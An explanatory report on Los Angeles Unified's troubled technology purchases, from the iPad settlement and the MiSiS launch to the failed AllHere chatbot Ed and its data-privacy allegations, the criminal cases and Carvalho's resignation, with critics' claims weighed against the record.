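On 13 April 2015, the district's general counsel wrote to Apple that the district was "extremely dissatisfied" with Pearson's work and wanted a refund for licences it could not use. By September, Cortines had a tentative $6.4 million settlement. Apple would pay $4.2 million, and Lenovo, which also supplied the programme, would give a $2.2 million credit, according to *L.A. Mulls Proposed Settlement With Apple, Lenovo Over Troubled Tech Project* (Cavanagh, 2015).

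When the board approved the deal in October, Pearson was paying the full $6.45 million. It sent the district $4.2 million and reimbursed Lenovo for a $2.25 million credit. Neither Pearson nor the district would explain the change to KPCC, according to *LAUSD iPad settlement now coming out of Pearson's pocket*. The district now called the agreement "amicable" and no longer blamed Pearson for the software's problems, and Pearson did not apologise.

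If the committee was right that the first phase of the curriculum cost $4.5 million to $9 million, the district recovered a good part of that spending, with about a third of the recovered amount coming as credit. The district kept the iPads and received no refund or credit for them.

### MiSiS, the student records system

In August 2014, as the emails were coming out, the district was also struggling with My Integrated Student Information System (MiSiS), the software schools depended on for class schedules and student records. It malfunctioned at the start of the school year, and some students had trouble getting into courses they needed to graduate or qualify for university.

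Ron Chandler, the chief information officer, defended the launch at a board meeting that month. "The issues were not great enough to not use the new system," he said, according to an account reposted by the schools blog 4LAKids (2014). Officials said they had stabilised the software but wouldn't promise that no new faults would appear.

The district's inspector general disagreed about the launch and found widespread and serious mistakes by senior managers. But the auditors never interviewed Superintendent Deasy or discussed his part in the launch. Some board members thought he should have done more to help the students affected.

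MiSiS did more immediate harm than the iPads because a school could go back to textbooks but couldn't run without class schedules. The district launched both projects before the products were ready, and schools had to find ways around the gaps.

### From iPads to a mixture of devices

The board had begun to move away from a single device in November 2013, when it ordered a trial of laptops in high schools. The next year, 20 high schools chose among six laptop models, while another 27 had to wait for a new round of bidding.

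Experts disagreed about this change. Mark Edwards, the superintendent of a much-praised one-to-one programme in Mooresville, North Carolina, told Herold that a standard device makes training and repairs easier and gives students equal access. Wilson agreed, provided the device was a laptop, because older students need to write and make things. Both thought it was a mistake to buy every grade's curriculum from one publisher. Giving every student the same device was therefore defensible, but Los Angeles chose the wrong device for many teenagers and bought an unfinished curriculum.

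Cortines renamed the programme the Instructional Technology Initiative and expanded it more slowly. In September 2015, another 30 schools were waiting for 19,000 devices, according to LA School Report. By 2017, students could use more than 124,000 iPads, as well as other computers, though many still had to share. That count suggests that most of the tablets from the Deasy years remained in service and that the district got several years of use from them, though not in the way it had planned.

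### The laptops of 2020

The pandemic led the district to provide a device for every student, which the iPad programme had not done. When the district closed its schools in March 2020, students needed a computer and an internet connection at home to attend class. Austin Beutner, the superintendent, announced an emergency plan to spend $100 million on devices and internet access, more than the district had paid Apple for all its iPads by April 2015.

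Other districts were doing the same. By the start of the 2021-22 school year, 96% of American public schools reported that they had given devices to students who needed them (Gecker, 2026, *America's tech-filled classrooms are facing a backlash against school-assigned devices*). Federal relief money helped pay for them. In 2024-25, 88% of public schools still assigned a device to every student (Huang, 2026, *Schools gave Students laptops, now some want them closed*).

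Nick Melvoin, the board member who later wrote the resolution on screen time, called the pandemic devices "a lifeline", a fair description given that Los Angeles schools stayed closed to most students for more than a year. The new laptops also served a simpler purpose than the iPads. They only had to connect students to their own teachers, while the iPad plan had depended on a new curriculum that teachers had never seen.

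This is good evidence that devices help when the alternative is no school, but not that they improve lessons once everyone is back in the classroom. Melvoin now estimates that few classrooms in the district use screens in ways that benefit learning.

The devices are also expensive to maintain. Fresno, the third-largest district in California, spends $4 million a year on repairing and replacing laptops, and has asked its 40,000 elementary students to return the ones they had taken home. In Los Angeles, the teachers' union puts the district's education technology contracts at $1.6 billion. That total covers many contracts, so it is not comparable with the iPad budget, but it indicates how much the district now buys to go with its devices.

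The old problem of distraction also returned. Anna Soffer, who teaches 6th grade in the district, told Gecker that a Chromebook was "a world of distraction" and said she competed with the game Minecraft for students' attention. Clementine, an eighth-grader, watched YouTube on a district Chromebook during the half-hour bus ride to school. In 2013, the students at Roosevelt had to delete a security profile to reach YouTube, but Clementine could open it without a workaround until the board voted in 2026 to block it.

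## What happened to the district's own chatbot, Ed?

Los Angeles Unified launched Ed, a chatbot for students and parents, on 20 March 2024. It withdrew Ed in June, after AllHere, the startup that built it, ran short of money and furloughed most of its staff. Federal prosecutors later charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with defrauding investors. Alberto Carvalho, the superintendent who promoted Ed, resigned in June 2026. Prosecutors had not charged him by then and do not appear to have charged him since.

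### A personal assistant for every student

Langreo (2024) reported at the launch that students could ask Ed about their grades, attendance and upcoming tests, and get suggestions for improving their schoolwork in their own time. Parents could ask questions such as "what grade does my child have in math?" Ed also pointed students towards mental health support. In a press release, Los Angeles Unified (2024) promised an individual action plan for every student.

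The district already held much of this information, but the generative model let families ask for it in ordinary language and get a conversational reply. *Whistleblower*, an investigation by Keierleber (2024) for the education news site The 74, reported that AllHere's programmers instructed the model to act as a "friendly, concise customer support agent" and to use words a third-grader could understand.

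Ed needed a child's records to answer questions about that child. The contract called for links to Welligent, which the district uses to track special education services, and to Whole Child, its central store of student data. Whole Child would provide attendance, grades, test results, demographic details and parents' contact information. Ed also worked with services from seven other companies, including the maker of ABCmouse, a learning program for young children.

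The district presented Ed as an animated talking sun. Governor Gavin Newsom and Mayor Karen Bass came to the launch, where Carvalho stood among balloon arches and announced "our nation's very first AI-powered learning-acceleration platform" (Young, 2024, *Los Angeles School District Launched a Splashy AI Chatbot*). He then toured the demonstration tables with someone dressed as Ed. A ten-year-old tried the chatbot at the event, although the rule that the moratorium replaced would have barred anyone under 13 from using generative AI.

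Carvalho told the audience, "We know it will succeed," according to The Markup's *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals* (2024). At a technology conference in San Diego the next month, he said that Ed would speak 100 languages, "fall in love with you", and turn a system of 540,000 students into 540,000 "schools of one". The 540,000 figure probably included students at independent charter schools.

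Far fewer people used Ed than the district had planned. Carvalho said at the launch that 55,000 students in 101 schools would get it immediately and everyone else by the autumn, but the district later spoke of "a small number of schools", each with a sample of students and parents. In July 2024, *Los Angeles Times* reporters struggled to find anyone who had used any part of it since the launch, and a district spokesperson would not tell The Markup how well it had worked. No one has published evidence that Ed helped students learn, and it probably had too few users for too short a time to produce any.

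### How AllHere won the work

Smith-Griffin, a Harvard graduate and former maths teacher, founded AllHere in 2016 to reduce school absences. The company first used attendance data to give teachers lists of students most likely to miss a lot of school. Teachers told Smith-Griffin that the lists weren't much help, so AllHere switched to automated text messages that encouraged parents to get their children to class, LA School Report found.

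A text-messaging service needs some of the same data as Ed, but its task is much narrower. Ed had to interpret any question a child might type, find the right records in several databases and write a reply. Chris Whiteley, AllHere's former senior director of software engineering, told Keierleber that the company had never built anything like Ed. Keierleber and Moore (2026) wrote in *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* that AllHere had "little to no artificial intelligence experience".

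The district says it chose AllHere through a competitive request for proposals that drew "multiple responses". It has not named the other bidders. In September 2024, The 74 asked for all the bids and the district's assessment of AllHere's qualifications. Seventeen months later, a paralegal in the district's legal office wrote back to ask whether The 74 still wanted them. Without those documents, outsiders can't judge whether AllHere made the best offer or whether a more experienced company also bid.

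The contract took effect on 1 July 2023 and capped spending at $6.2 million over five years. AllHere worked as a consultant, and the district kept the rights to the chatbot. The district has said it paid about $3 million. AllHere's bankruptcy records list an unpaid balance of $2.88 million, which would mean the district paid about $3.3 million. Either amount is less than 5% of what the district had paid Apple for iPads by April 2015.

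### Debra Kerr and the meeting before the contract

Much of the suspicion about the contract concerns Debra Kerr, an education sales consultant who represented AllHere. Kerr had known Carvalho since at least 2010, when he ran the Miami schools and she worked for Pearson, the publisher that later supplied the iPad curriculum. Her son Richard, an AllHere account manager, said he had pitched the company to Los Angeles school leaders and that his mother "had a lot to do with" winning the contract.

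Carvalho has said he played no part in choosing AllHere. Keierleber and Moore obtained calendar entries that raise questions about this. One shows an hour set aside for Carvalho to meet Kerr on 21 October 2022. Another is an invitation from Kerr to an "AllHere Meeting" at district headquarters on 18 January 2023, five months before the school board voted on the contract. The invitees included Smith-Griffin and several senior district staff.

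The invitation shows that AllHere's saleswoman could call district staff to a meeting well before the vote, but it is weaker evidence than the emails in the iPad inquiry, because nobody has confirmed that the meeting happened or what it was about. Keierleber and Moore did not list Carvalho, and most of the staff they named worked in communications, fundraising or partnerships. A company trying to influence a software contract would be more likely to want to meet the people writing the requirements or scoring the bids.

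Carvalho's former district, Miami-Dade, had also hired AllHere. In October 2022, eight months after he moved to Los Angeles, the Miami-Dade school board awarded the company $1.89 million over three years for its text-messaging service. Carvalho told the *Los Angeles Times* that he had nothing to do with that deal either, but the paper reported that bidding had begun while he still led the Miami-Dade district.

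### How the company collapsed

AllHere went from an admired startup to a bankrupt one in about four months.

- **April 2024:** *Time* names AllHere among the world's top education technology companies. AllHere lays off Whiteley.
- **14 June:** The company announces on its website that it has furloughed most of its employees because of its "current financial position". The district learns around this time that Smith-Griffin has left.
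- **Later in June:** The district takes Ed offline.
- **Mid-August:** AllHere files for bankruptcy in Delaware under Chapter 7, the form in which a court-appointed trustee sells what is left of a company.
- **September:** One of the company's few remaining executives admits at a hearing that AllHere can't fulfil its contract with Los Angeles.
- **November:** FBI agents arrest Smith-Griffin. Miami-Dade moves to bar AllHere from its contracts for three years.

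In the first weeks, a district spokesperson said that several businesses were interested in buying AllHere and that Ed "belongs to Los Angeles Unified". But owning the rights to the chatbot did not give the district a team to finish it or keep it running.

AllHere found no buyer, and its bankruptcy records show why it was hard to sell. Keierleber (2024) reported in *Ed tech startup behind L.A. schools' failed $6M AI chatbot* that the company had $18,000 in savings and one physical asset, a $500 laptop whose password Smith-Griffin had not handed over. Ten school districts still had contracts with AllHere, but only one, in Weehawken, New Jersey, wanted the chatbot platform it had developed for Los Angeles.

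AllHere reported revenue of $2.4 million for 2023 and $587,000 for the part of 2024 before it filed for bankruptcy. The total, just under $3 million, is about what Los Angeles Unified says it paid the company. The match is partly a coincidence, because AllHere had other customers and companies don't always record revenue when the money arrives. Still, the district must have supplied most of AllHere's income while the company was building Ed.

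Kerr, the largest creditor, told the hearing that AllHere owed her $630,000 in commission, equal to a tenth of the contract's maximum value. Toby Jackson, the executive winding up the company, said he had no invoices to support the claim.

District officials have said the district received the services it paid for and that the collapse did not harm it financially. Keierleber and Moore found this hard to verify because the district had not released AllHere's invoices or explained what became of the software. The district avoided paying the second half of the contract, but $3 million for about three months of a little-used chatbot hardly seems like full value, even if AllHere delivered all the work it billed for.

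### The former employee's warnings

Before AllHere's troubles became public, Whiteley wrote to the district, its inspector general and state education officials to warn them about how Ed handled student data. He told The 74 that none of them had replied.

His complaint was about what happened between a question and its answer. When someone typed a message, Ed combined it with information about the student and sent the whole package, known as a prompt, to a Microsoft AI service connected to ChatGPT. Whiteley said that AllHere put personal information in every prompt, even when the question didn't call for it. When someone typed "Hello", for example, Ed responded with the student's grades, progress towards graduation and other personal details. He also said that:

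- Ed sent seven out of every eight requests to servers abroad, in countries such as Japan, Sweden and Australia.
- AllHere shared prompts with other companies unnecessarily, and some of those companies kept logs of the data.

Security specialists try to limit such exposure through data minimisation, which means collecting and processing only the information needed for a task. Answering a question about tomorrow's maths test might require a class schedule, but not a child's disability record. Each unnecessary copy gives hackers another chance to steal the information, and data processed abroad may come under another country's surveillance laws.

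Whiteley had lost his job at AllHere and may have had a grievance. But he gave The 74 some of the chatbot's source code, and Keierleber's description of it supports his account of the foreign servers. That makes his technical claims more credible, but they are still allegations. Neither the district nor any outside investigator has published a test of the software, and no one has shown that a hacker obtained student data through Ed.

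The district replied that it took the concerns seriously and that AllHere could not store student data outside the United States without written consent. This did not answer Whiteley's main complaint, which was that the company was processing data abroad, whether or not it stored any there. In a statement quoted in EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024), the district also said it had "closely reviewed" Ed throughout its development for compliance with privacy law and district rules. If Whiteley was right, the district either missed a serious problem in those reviews or failed to act on it.

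A separate theft of student data caused confusion. In mid-June 2024, a hacker offered to sell Los Angeles records for $150,000, and the district said the data had come from a vendor's account with Snowflake, a cloud storage company. The Whole Child database, which Ed was supposed to draw on, was also on Snowflake. The district said its investigation had found no connection between the theft and Ed, and that its staff processed Whole Child data internally before sending any to AllHere. No evidence has emerged to contradict these statements.

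### A task force with no published findings

Carvalho promised that a task force of outside experts would find out what had gone wrong with AllHere and recommend ways to improve the district's bidding. In July 2024, he told the *Los Angeles Times* that he expected it to finish in about three months. By March 2026, Keierleber and Moore could find no published results or further news of the task force.

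The district's inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct, also opened an inquiry. Investigators met Whiteley on 2 July 2024, the day after The 74 published his claims, and he told LA School Report that they seemed to be "after the truth". But the inspector general's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 don't mention AllHere. The 2024 report covers 62 new cases and nearly $2.5 million in waste. Inspector General Sue Stengel stepped down at the end of 2025.

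At the time, the teachers' union urged the district to hire outside lawyers, and board member Rocío Rivas wrote on Facebook on 31 July 2024 that the district had begun investigating whether student data was compromised, according to LAist's *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD's AI chatbot, fails*. Carvalho's lawyers now say the district's inquiries into AllHere "cleared" him of misconduct. That may be accurate, but parents whose children's records went into Ed have had no public report on whether AllHere protected those records.

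### The charges against Joanna Smith-Griffin

Smith-Griffin is the only person known to face criminal charges over AllHere. In *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced her arrest in North Carolina on 19 November 2024. Prosecutors charged her with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison, and with aggravated identity theft, which carries a mandatory two-year sentence.

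According to the indictment, Smith-Griffin gave investors false figures in the spring of 2021:

| | What she allegedly told investors | What prosecutors say was true |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2020 | About $3.7 million | About $11,000 |
| Cash on hand | About $2.5 million | About $494,000 |
| Customers | Included the New York City and Atlanta school systems | No contract with either |

The revenue figure Smith-Griffin allegedly gave investors was more than 300 times the real one. Prosecutors say she kept deceiving investors until the company collapsed and obtained nearly $10 million from them. They say she also sought $35 million from a private equity firm, which decided not to invest. They accuse her of spending some of the money on her wedding and a down payment on a house. When AllHere's investors and its accountant accidentally discovered the discrepancies, she allegedly set up a fake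 email account in the name of the company's financial consultant and used it to send more false documents to her largest investor.

She pleaded not guilty in December 2024. By April 2025, her lawyers and the prosecutors were discussing how to resolve the case, according to Law360's *USA v. Smith-Grffin*. The court postponed conferences three times in 2025 to give them more time, the last for 60 days from 25 September. In March 2026, Keierleber and Moore found no later activity in the court file. No plea deal, trial or verdict appears to have followed, so the charges seem to have still been unresolved in December 2026.

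Prosecutors have not accused Smith-Griffin of defrauding Los Angeles Unified. The alleged fraud covers the months in 2023 when the district was assessing AllHere, but it is unclear what financial records staff asked for or saw. Professional investors with millions at stake apparently missed the deception for years, so it would be harsh to blame school officials for missing it too. AllHere's lack of experience with this kind of software was much easier to spot.

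### The FBI searches

On 25 February 2026, FBI agents searched Carvalho's home in the San Pedro neighbourhood, the district's headquarters and a house in Southwest Ranches, near Miami, CBS News reported. The *Miami Herald* identified the Florida house as Kerr's. Two days later, the school board put Carvalho on paid leave.

Federal authorities have said the Florida search was linked to the two in Los Angeles, but they have not publicly said they are investigating AllHere or its contract. Many reports have treated the connection as settled, and EdSource (2026) called AllHere "the company at the heart of" the investigation. The search of Kerr's house makes this a reasonable inference, but the warrants were under seal, and Kerr and Carvalho's dealings began well before Ed.

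The investigation may also extend to Carvalho's years in Florida. A grand jury has subpoenaed people in the Miami-Dade school system for records from its inspector general and from a fundraising foundation that Carvalho oversaw as superintendent there, according to unnamed sources in a *Los Angeles Times* story that Education Week (2026) republished. Prosecutors can still end an inquiry without charging anyone, as they did with the iPads. Kerr had not been charged as of that March report.

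Carvalho made his first public statement on 10 March, through his lawyers and a spokesperson. He denied wrongdoing, noted that prosecutors had presented no evidence that he broke federal law and asked the board to reinstate him. The statement said he was confident that he would be shown to have acted "in the best interests of students".

### The board's letter and the resignation

By then, the board was moving towards dismissing Carvalho. In a confidential letter to him on 8 June, its president, Scott Schmerelson, accused him of "unprofessional conduct" and "unsatisfactory performance". The district released the letter to LAist two months later. Dale (2026) reported in *Newly-released letters show LAUSD moved to fire Carvalho before he resigned* that Schmerelson had alleged more than a dozen violations of district policy and, in some cases, state law.

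Two of the allegations involve AllHere. The board accused Carvalho of accepting $4,633.37 in travel and lodging from the company to speak at a conference, and of attending dinners while the district was deciding on the contract. The dinners may be the more serious allegation. They would not prove that he influenced the choice of AllHere, but they would be hard to reconcile with his claim that he kept his distance from it.

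Earlier reports, based on unnamed sources, said that according to the letter, AllHere paid for Carvalho to visit the White House in 2023. Dale, drawing on the letter itself, mentions only the conference and reports that a different vendor, the online counselling company Hazel Health, paid for trips to Washington.

Most of the letter covers allegations unrelated to Ed. It lists about two dozen payments and gifts that Carvalho allegedly left off his annual financial disclosures between 2022 and 2024, including consulting fees and tickets to a Dodgers game. The board also accused him of using his district driver for personal errands and of asking staff to let him use Telegram, a messaging app the district considered a security risk.

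Carvalho's lawyers answered with a 12-page rebuttal that called the letter a "political hit job". They argued that the trips were public, that he had often discussed them with the district's top lawyer and that his contract allowed personal use of the car. They wrote that he had never intentionally hidden income or gifts, and that he had missed the latest disclosure deadline because the FBI had seized the records he needed. They also pointed out that the board had unanimously renewed his contract in September 2025. By then, Ed had been offline for more than a year and Smith-Griffin was under indictment. The board evidently did not consider the chatbot's failure a reason to replace him, though it may not have known about the payments.

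In talks over his departure, Carvalho proposed a settlement worth more than $1 million and wanted the district to cover his legal fees, while the district offered several months' pay, according to *Los Angeles Times* reporting summarised by EdSource. Dismissal for cause would have left him with no payout. He resigned late on Sunday 21 June, days before the board planned to vote, and a district spokesperson said afterwards that there was no settlement. In his resignation letter, he said he was leaving so the district could stay focused on students.

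The board never voted on the allegations because he left first, so they remain the district's accusations, which he disputes. On 4 August, his lawyers said the district had investigated thoroughly and "found no evidence" that he broke federal law in his dealings with AllHere or any other vendor. They cited an "investigation report" released the day before. Dale described only the exchange of letters, so it is unclear whether the lawyers meant a separate document. The district would not answer further questions about the letters or say whether it was still investigating him.

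## What do Diane Ravitch and other critics claim, and does the record support them?

Diane Ravitch is a historian of education who was an assistant secretary in the federal Department of Education in the early 1990s. She once supported standardised testing and school choice, later turned against both, and is now one of the best-known critics of private companies' influence on public schools. On 4 September, two days after Los Angeles disclosed its AI block, she discussed the block in a blog post, *Los Angeles School District Limits AI in Classrooms* (2026).

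She wrote that the district's past with technology included "massive purchases of a laptop for every student and allegations of payoffs by vendors". In the post, she did not identify the purchases or the vendors.

Ravitch also wrote that research keeps showing that technology harms learning, but she cited no study. She called AI an unreliable shortcut. A chatbot had told her that a "proficient" score on the national NAEP tests meant a student was working at grade level, when the standard is higher, and had confused a friend of hers with someone else. It apologised for both errors. She compared using AI for schoolwork to copying from an encyclopedia, but said encyclopedias usually have fact-checkers. She also said students who hand in AI essays are cheating.

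Ravitch's two complaints about AI, that it makes errors and that it lets students skip work, are independent. Better chatbots would weaken the first but strengthen the second, because a student who hands in a flawless AI essay has skipped as much work as one who hands in a bad one.

### A laptop for every student

The district did provide a device for every student, mostly laptops, but only after it closed its schools in 2020. "We sent every kid in L.A. home with a device," board member Nick Melvoin recalled in Yu's report on the April screen-time vote. The district's notorious iPad purchase came earlier, and it abandoned that purchase partway through.

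Ravitch (2013) criticised "a $1 billion purchase of iPads for every student", and in a later post, *An Excellent Editorial in the Los Angeles Times about the iPad Debacle*, she put the cost at $1.3 billion. She was right at the time about the device, but both sums were estimates for the complete project, and the district never spent close to either.

Other critics also treated projections as actual spending. According to a magazine article reposted by 4LAKidsNews (2013), Pearson, which supplied the iPads' curriculum, stood to make $75 million a year from licences costing up to $100 per student. That would have required at least 750,000 licences, more than the number of iPads the district planned to buy.

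Ravitch's 2026 sentence is literally true of the pandemic laptops but wrong about the iPads. The difference affects her argument because the district bought the laptops when students had no other way to attend class, but faced no such emergency when it bought the iPads in 2013.

### Allegations of payoffs

Most of Ravitch's complaints about the iPads were about things that can make a competition unfair without a company giving an official money or gifts in return for business, such as friendly emails and private meetings. In 2013 she pointed out that Superintendent John Deasy had appeared in a commercial for Apple and that his deputy, Jaime Aquino, had worked for America's Choice, a company Pearson owned. Aquino said that his old job had nothing to do with the choice of Pearson. *iPad Scandal Grows in L.A., Raising Leadership Questions* (Kerchner, 2014) reports that he also denied steering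 the contracts improperly. Federal investigators brought no charges, and no evidence has emerged that either man profited.

In the Ed affair, the school board accused Alberto Carvalho, then the superintendent, of accepting travel and lodging from AllHere. He disputes the accusations, and prosecutors have not charged him. A March story that Education Week republished cited two unnamed sources who said that at least one person associated with AllHere's transactions was cooperating with federal prosecutors. This suggests that the investigation was still active, but it does not reveal whom prosecutors suspected.

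By far the largest alleged payoff involves a company that had nothing to do with iPads or Ed.

### The Innive case

In March 2026, the Los Angeles County district attorney, Nathan Hochman, charged a former district technology manager, Hong "Grace" Peng, and a software executive, Gautham Sampath, over contracts with Innive, a Texas company. Prosecutors say that between 2018 and 2022, Peng helped approve or recommend more than $22 million in payments to Innive, and Sampath paid her over $3 million, according to LAist's *District attorney files felony charges against former LAUSD employee*.

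The two defendants face felony charges of money laundering and of having a financial interest in a contract made in an official capacity. Prosecutors also charged Sampath with helping an official have such an interest. Both defendants have pleaded not guilty.

The district filed its own lawsuit in April against Peng, Sampath and Innive to recover the $22 million, as Blume (2026) reported in *LAUSD Tries to Reclaim $22 Million After Alleged Money-Laundering Scheme*. The suit describes an arrangement that began with the scoring of bids and continued through change orders, which raise the price of a contract or extend it after the district has signed. Its main allegations, with some text messages from the criminal complaint, are:

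- **February 2018:** Peng gives Innive the higher score in a competition, and Innive wins the contract. A month later, she asks Sampath about sending him bank details for DDManta, a company she allegedly owned or controlled.
- **May 2019:** Peng signs a change order that adds $270,344. Sampath texts that nearly $1 million is on its way to her and would be easy to trace unless they used several companies. A note on her office phone includes the instruction "Redirect more business to Innive".
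- **July 2020:** Peng gives Innive her highest score in a competition for a new agreement. By now she is requesting and managing large change orders herself, including one that year for $1,197,600.
- **March 2021:** Someone sets up a second company, Hexalytics, which lists the district as a customer although it has no contract there. Peng presents herself as its vice president for business development, and Sampath is linked to it as chief executive.

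The suit alleges that Innive's money reached DDManta through at least six other companies. In one of the texts, Peng allegedly told Sampath, "I broke all law for you already lol." In another, she suggested giving Innive's workers more to do and then charging for more hours.

Peng declined to comment to LAist, and her lawyer declined to discuss the lawsuit. Sampath's lawyer, Michael Kraut, said prosecutors had "jumped the gun". He said Sampath did not know how the district had awarded the contract and that Innive had delivered exactly what it promised. According to Kraut, the $3 million concerned other "long-term contractual issues" with Peng and had "nothing to do" with the district.

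If Innive did the work, the district may have got useful software for its money, but Peng could still have had a conflict of interest. The district argues that a public body can recover what it paid under an illegal contract without returning what it received. Kraut's explanation of the $3 million, a separate business deal with Sampath, would itself have been a financial connection to Innive's staff, which Peng allegedly certified she did not have. No court has yet tested any of this, including what the text messages meant.

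The district learned of the alleged scheme by chance in April 2022, when a former employee who had gone to work for Innive told a member of the district's technology staff at a professional conference that Peng was working for Sampath. The staff member told a supervisor, who alerted the inspector general. LAUSD stressed in its *Statement Regarding Felony Charges Against Former Los Angeles Unified Employee* (2026) that the referral came as soon as a supervisor learned of the possible conflict. Peng resigned in October 2022. The district's staff seem to have acted promptly on the tip, but its routine checks, which included asking Peng herself whether she had a conflict, had apparently missed the relationship for four years.

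Blume reported that the case is unrelated to the FBI's searches of Carvalho's home and office. The case mostly concerns work on MiSiS, the student records system, so it is not evidence about laptops or AI in classrooms.

| Episode | Closeness to the vendor | Alleged payment or gift to an official | Criminal charges | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPads | Officials held private talks with Apple and Pearson before bidding | No evidence of personal gain; Pearson's foundation paid part of the cost of a staff conference | None | None |
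| Ed | AllHere's saleswoman had known Carvalho for years | $4,633.37 in travel and lodging for Carvalho, according to the board | AllHere's founder, over money from investors; she pleaded not guilty | None known |
| Innive | Peng allegedly hid a financial relationship with Sampath | More than $3 million to Peng | Peng and Sampath; both pleaded not guilty | None known |

"Allegations of payoffs" is therefore a fair description, and it has been much easier to defend since March 2026 than it was when Ravitch was writing about iPads. However, courts have not found that the district's vendors bribed its staff.

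### Influence without bribery

Companies can influence what schools buy without paying officials. In *Coding Kids: Big Tech's Battle to Remake Public Schools*, Natasha Singer, a *New York Times* reporter who has covered technology in schools for more than a decade, describes how companies persuade officials. She sees a repeating cycle in which the industry offers schools a new product or subject and promises that it will transform teaching, make education fairer and prepare children for good jobs.

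In *Natasha Singer Details Tech's Grip on Public Schools*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Singer traces a cycle in school technology from Apple's desktop computers in the 1980s to Google's Chromebooks in the 2010s and then to the campaign to teach every child to code. The non-profit Code.org promoted coding with a viral video starring Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg. Singer accepts that its founders meant well. They had benefited from computer science and wanted children to have the same chance, but they also knew that technology companies were competing to hire programmers. Schools went along because they needed resources and wanted to prepare students for adult life.

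Los Angeles fits this account well. Deasy presented the iPads as a matter of civil rights, and Carvalho promised that Ed would give each student a "school of one". Both could believe in what they were buying without being bribed. Singer's cycle explains less about the laptops of 2020, which the district needed regardless of what the industry promised. A history of exaggerated promises is a good reason to ask for evidence about the next product, but it can't show that the product will fail.

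Lila Byock of Schools Beyond Screens had corporate influence in mind when she celebrated the moratoriums in Los Angeles and New York. In April, the group had called for a policy "not guided by Big Tech talking points", Langreo and Prothero reported. The iPad emails and Google's terms for its search engine partly support that complaint. But Byock also objects to what children do with school devices, and that objection doesn't depend on how the district bought them. She found her own child using a school iPad to watch YouTube and play Fortnite, according to NBC reporting quoted on the education blog Curmudgucation (2026). The district had banned phones, Byock said, but students were using school devices "in exactly the same way".

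Ivy Kim, a columnist for UCLA's student newspaper, the Daily Bruin, objected to what the district had given up to pay for its chatbot, Ed. In *LAUSD’s AI misstep shows what happens when technology comes before students* (2026), Kim argued that Ed was "hardly a necessity" whether or not anyone had committed fraud. At three-quarters of the district's schools, at least 80% of students are low-income, and the district plans to cut funding for its Black Student Achievement Plan by 86% in 2027-28. It also plans cuts to a $600 million fund for staff and resources at the neediest schools. A former district student told Kim that the money could have gone to school supplies and better lunches.

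Kim uses the contract's maximum of $6 million, while the district says it paid about $3 million. The $3 million is half of one percent of the fund for needy schools, or roughly $8 for each current student, so cancelling Ed would not have prevented the cuts. But Kim is right that a district short of money should have a clear idea of what a product will do for students before paying for it.

### Bad purchases and useful tools

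A district can get a useful product through a flawed purchase, and MiSiS is the best local example. After the records system's disastrous launch in 2014, staff and contractors, including Innive, gradually made it work, and schools still use it. The district will still have a working system even if prosecutors prove everything they allege about Peng and Sampath. A school can also follow every bidding rule and end up with software that doesn't help students learn.

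Most of the advice experts drew from Carvalho's downfall was about how to buy technology. In *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure*, Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino (2026) reported the experts' view that software often works best on narrowly defined problems, so districts should distrust any company that says its AI can do everything. Natalie Milman, a professor at George Washington University, recommended trying a tool with a small group first and asking the users what they thought. Rachel White, who studies superintendents at the University of Texas at Austin, wanted several people to vet each vendor and warned against relying on a trusted colleague's recommendation.

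The moratorium does none of this and leaves the rules for choosing vendors unchanged. Melvoin, who led the campaign on the board for screen limits, questioned whether a complete ban was wise for older teenagers, who he said would need to understand the technology. He made the point to Dana Goldstein of *The New York Times*, whose article Ravitch quoted in her post.

Supporters of school devices can also point to the students who had none. The campaign to close the "digital divide" between children with and without computers began well before the pandemic, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026). Devices also make up for other shortages. Armaghan Khan, the science teacher, uses simulated car crashes because his school can't pay for experiments. He told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public, that his "hands are kind of tied" in what he can offer.

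This is a serious answer to Kim, because poorer students gained most from devices their families couldn't afford. Tanya Ortiz Franklin, a board member who helped draft the screen-time resolution, acknowledged to Chalkbeat that the parents she had heard from were mostly better off. She said this was because they had the free time and means to come downtown, and that other families' silence didn't mean the issue was unimportant.

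But many schools moved money from textbooks and workbooks to digital products during the pandemic, so some students who gained a laptop lost printed books. The access argument is also weaker for chatbots than for laptops, since many teenagers can already use a chatbot on a phone.

### Did past purchases lead to the moratorium?

No district official or board member appears to have cited the iPads, Ed or Innive as a reason for blocking AI. Staff instead pointed to the screen-time vote, a review of safeguards and how new the technology is, according to Blume, K-12 Dive and Dale.

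The board members behind the screen-time vote did not cite old contracts either. Melvoin said the district had never reset its habits after the pandemic. When Chalkbeat asked Ortiz Franklin why she had voted for limits, she mentioned her two small children, lessons in which students seemed less engaged and talked less about what they were learning, and *The Anxious Generation*, a book that blames phones and social media for a decline in young people's mental health. She also praised Schools Beyond Screens, whose members had started coming to see the board in December, and called them "relentless". Asked whether she wished the board had acted sooner, she spoke of YouTube and games.

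Officials may have reasons they don't give in public, and a district under federal investigation has an incentive not to talk about AllHere. But the timing also makes past purchases an unlikely main cause of the limits. Los Angeles kept buying devices for a decade after the iPad programme collapsed, and it let older students use approved AI tools for another two school years after Ed failed in June 2024.

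Places without this history have also restricted classroom technology. New York City, which had no experience comparable to Ed, announced its AI ban on the same day. By April 2026, at least 17 states had passed or were considering limits on digital technology during school hours, according to Langreo and Prothero. They also cited a survey of 596 educators in which 61% said most parents thought schools used too much technology. Goldstein attributed the bans in both cities to this wider parent movement, and that explanation is more convincing.

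The Ed affair may still have contributed indirectly to the block. Carvalho promoted AI enthusiastically, and senior staff would probably have hesitated to block it for every student while he was in charge. This is a guess, since nobody involved has said that his departure made the block possible.

The evidence that past purchases damaged public trust is much better. After the searches, Parents Supporting Teachers told LA School Report that there had always been a "lingering worry" and linked it to a wider lack of transparency and accountability in the district. Experts told Peetz Stephens and colleagues that the affair could add to the national backlash against classroom technology. Parents who remember Ed have good reason to doubt the district's promises that an AI tool is safe, even if Ed played no part in the staff's decision.

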